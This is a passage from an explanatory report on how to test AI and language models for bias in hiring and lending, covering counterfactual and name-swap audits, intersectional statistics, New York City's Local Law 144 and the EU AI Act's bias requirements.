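Suppose that incomes average $40,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, and the bank lends to anyone who earns at least $47,000. An applicant from B earns $36,000. If the diagram's equations keep the applicant $6,000 above the group average, the same person would earn $46,000 in A, and the bank would refuse the loan in either group. If the equations keep the applicant 20% above the group average, the person would earn $48,000 in A and get the loan. Both equations fit the average incomes equally well, so the result of the fairness test depends on an assumption about what the applicant would have earned in A, which nobody can observe.

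The method also assumes that the diagram is correct and that no unmeasured factor affects both the protected attribute and the rest of the record. It is unclear what changing someone's ethnicity would involve, since it could mean a different name, different parents or a different childhood. Somebody also has to decide which influences are acceptable. A bank might defend using income even where discrimination has lowered it, and nobody can judge that defence from data alone.

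The causal approach is still useful because it requires testers to write these assumptions down. If the decision stays the same under several plausible causal diagrams, the result is much more convincing than one from a single swap.

### Swapping names in prompts to language models

A résumé seldom states a person's ethnicity, so testers of language models usually change the name. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives each model 24,024 pairs of résumés with a White and a Black version, and calculates the gap in callback rates:

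gap = 100 × [P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)].

The gap in callback rates does not show how many individual decisions changed. Suppose that only the White version gets a callback in 300 pairs, and only the Black version in 180. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of about ±0.2, but the answer differs in 2% of pairs. Some of those differences may have nothing to do with the name, so the tester should also run identical résumés twice.

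Published results disagree about the size and direction of hiring bias. An, Huang and two colleagues reported in 2025 that five models, given about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities, scored women higher and Black men lower than equally qualified candidates. They estimated that this could change the probability of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. Also in 2025, Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company description and an instruction to be highly selective, and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

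*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study with 42 prompt templates, models gave the least favourable advice about Black women. In another, with more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favoured names that sounded White and female. But when Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

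Correcting for multiple comparisons matters because, with 36 independent comparisons and the usual 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84% if names have no effect. A comparison can also miss a real effect, especially one of only a point or two, so a result that is not significant does not prove that the effect is zero.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking for a rating instead of a ranking affected the results about as much as the demographic changes did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group, and the resulting changes in the answers only partly overlapped. A different cue could change the size of the apparent bias or even reverse it. A name may also suggest a person's age or social class, so a single pair of names is weak evidence about the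 effect of ethnicity. Testers should use many names, several other cues, and the exact prompt and output format that the employer will use.

Testers should also change the name on a résumé before the model summarizes it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites work on how names affect the summaries that models write of résumés, which can affect hiring decisions. Swapping the name only in the finished summary would miss this effect.

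A model that rejects everyone passes every swap test, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) audits competence as well as bias. It reports that some systems that looked unbiased were only matching keywords.

### Small and intersecting groups

A model can look fair for each attribute separately but not for combinations of them. Suppose that these four groups are equally large and have these approval rates:

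| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% |

The overall rate is 50% for men, women, A and B, so a tester who checks one attribute at a time will find nothing.

Galhotra and colleagues looked for such effects in the decision tree designed to be fair to both sexes. For 77.2% of people, changing one or more of sex, marital status and race could alter its prediction. The tree could reach this score without treating any combination specially, because the scores for changing each attribute alone were 11.2%, 36.1% and 36.6%, which add up to 83.9%. The score for sex and race together is better evidence of discrimination against particular combinations. At 52.5%, it exceeds the sum of their separate scores by 4.7 points, which suggests that some predictions changed only when both attributes did.

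Testing more groups also leaves fewer people in each. In the loan example, the 80% approval rate among good borrowers in B is based on only 20 people. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about ±21 percentage points, so the apparent equality could hide a serious gap.

Chance can also create a gap between groups. If a hiring tool selects 45% of applicants regardless of group, and an auditor divides the applicants into 14 groups of 50, the lowest selection rate will typically be about 33% and the highest about 57%, a ratio of 0.58. Auditors should report the size of every group and combine several years of data where possible. Swap tests avoid the problem of small groups, because a tester can generate any number of résumés for each group, but they cannot measure how accurate the model is for the group's real members.

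### What law and standards require

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool outputs scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

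The city's rules set no passing score. A common threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines of 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the loan model were a hiring tool, its ratio of 0.53 would be well below that, even though its error rates are equal. Yet the bank that chose purple applicants at random would score a perfect 1.0. An employer can use an impact ratio to decide where to investigate, but a high ratio is not evidence of equal treatment.

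The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. For systems it classes as high-risk, the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article does not name a fairness measure or set a threshold.

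These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Discrimination law already applies. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, after an investigation found a large gender gap in who saw them.

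Testing for fairness by ethnicity or health requires data that European privacy law normally restricts. Article 4a, added to the AI Act, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. These requirements may make it difficult for outsiders to repeat the test.

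prEN 18283, the standard that should fill in the details, is still a draft. It covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in data and models. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the standard's drafters hoped to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, and public comment opened in October. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, expects the final version to shape what counts as fair under Article 10 in practice. According to *Standardised bias?*, standards bodies are unlikely to agree easily on this, because bias is a contested concept.

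According to the summary from DIN, the German standards body, the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer under their specification of the system. A bank could try to argue that it wanted its model to use postcodes, so the resulting gap between ethnic groups falls outside the standard. That argument would not protect the bank if the gap amounted to illegal discrimination, which Article 10 covers regardless of the bank's intent.
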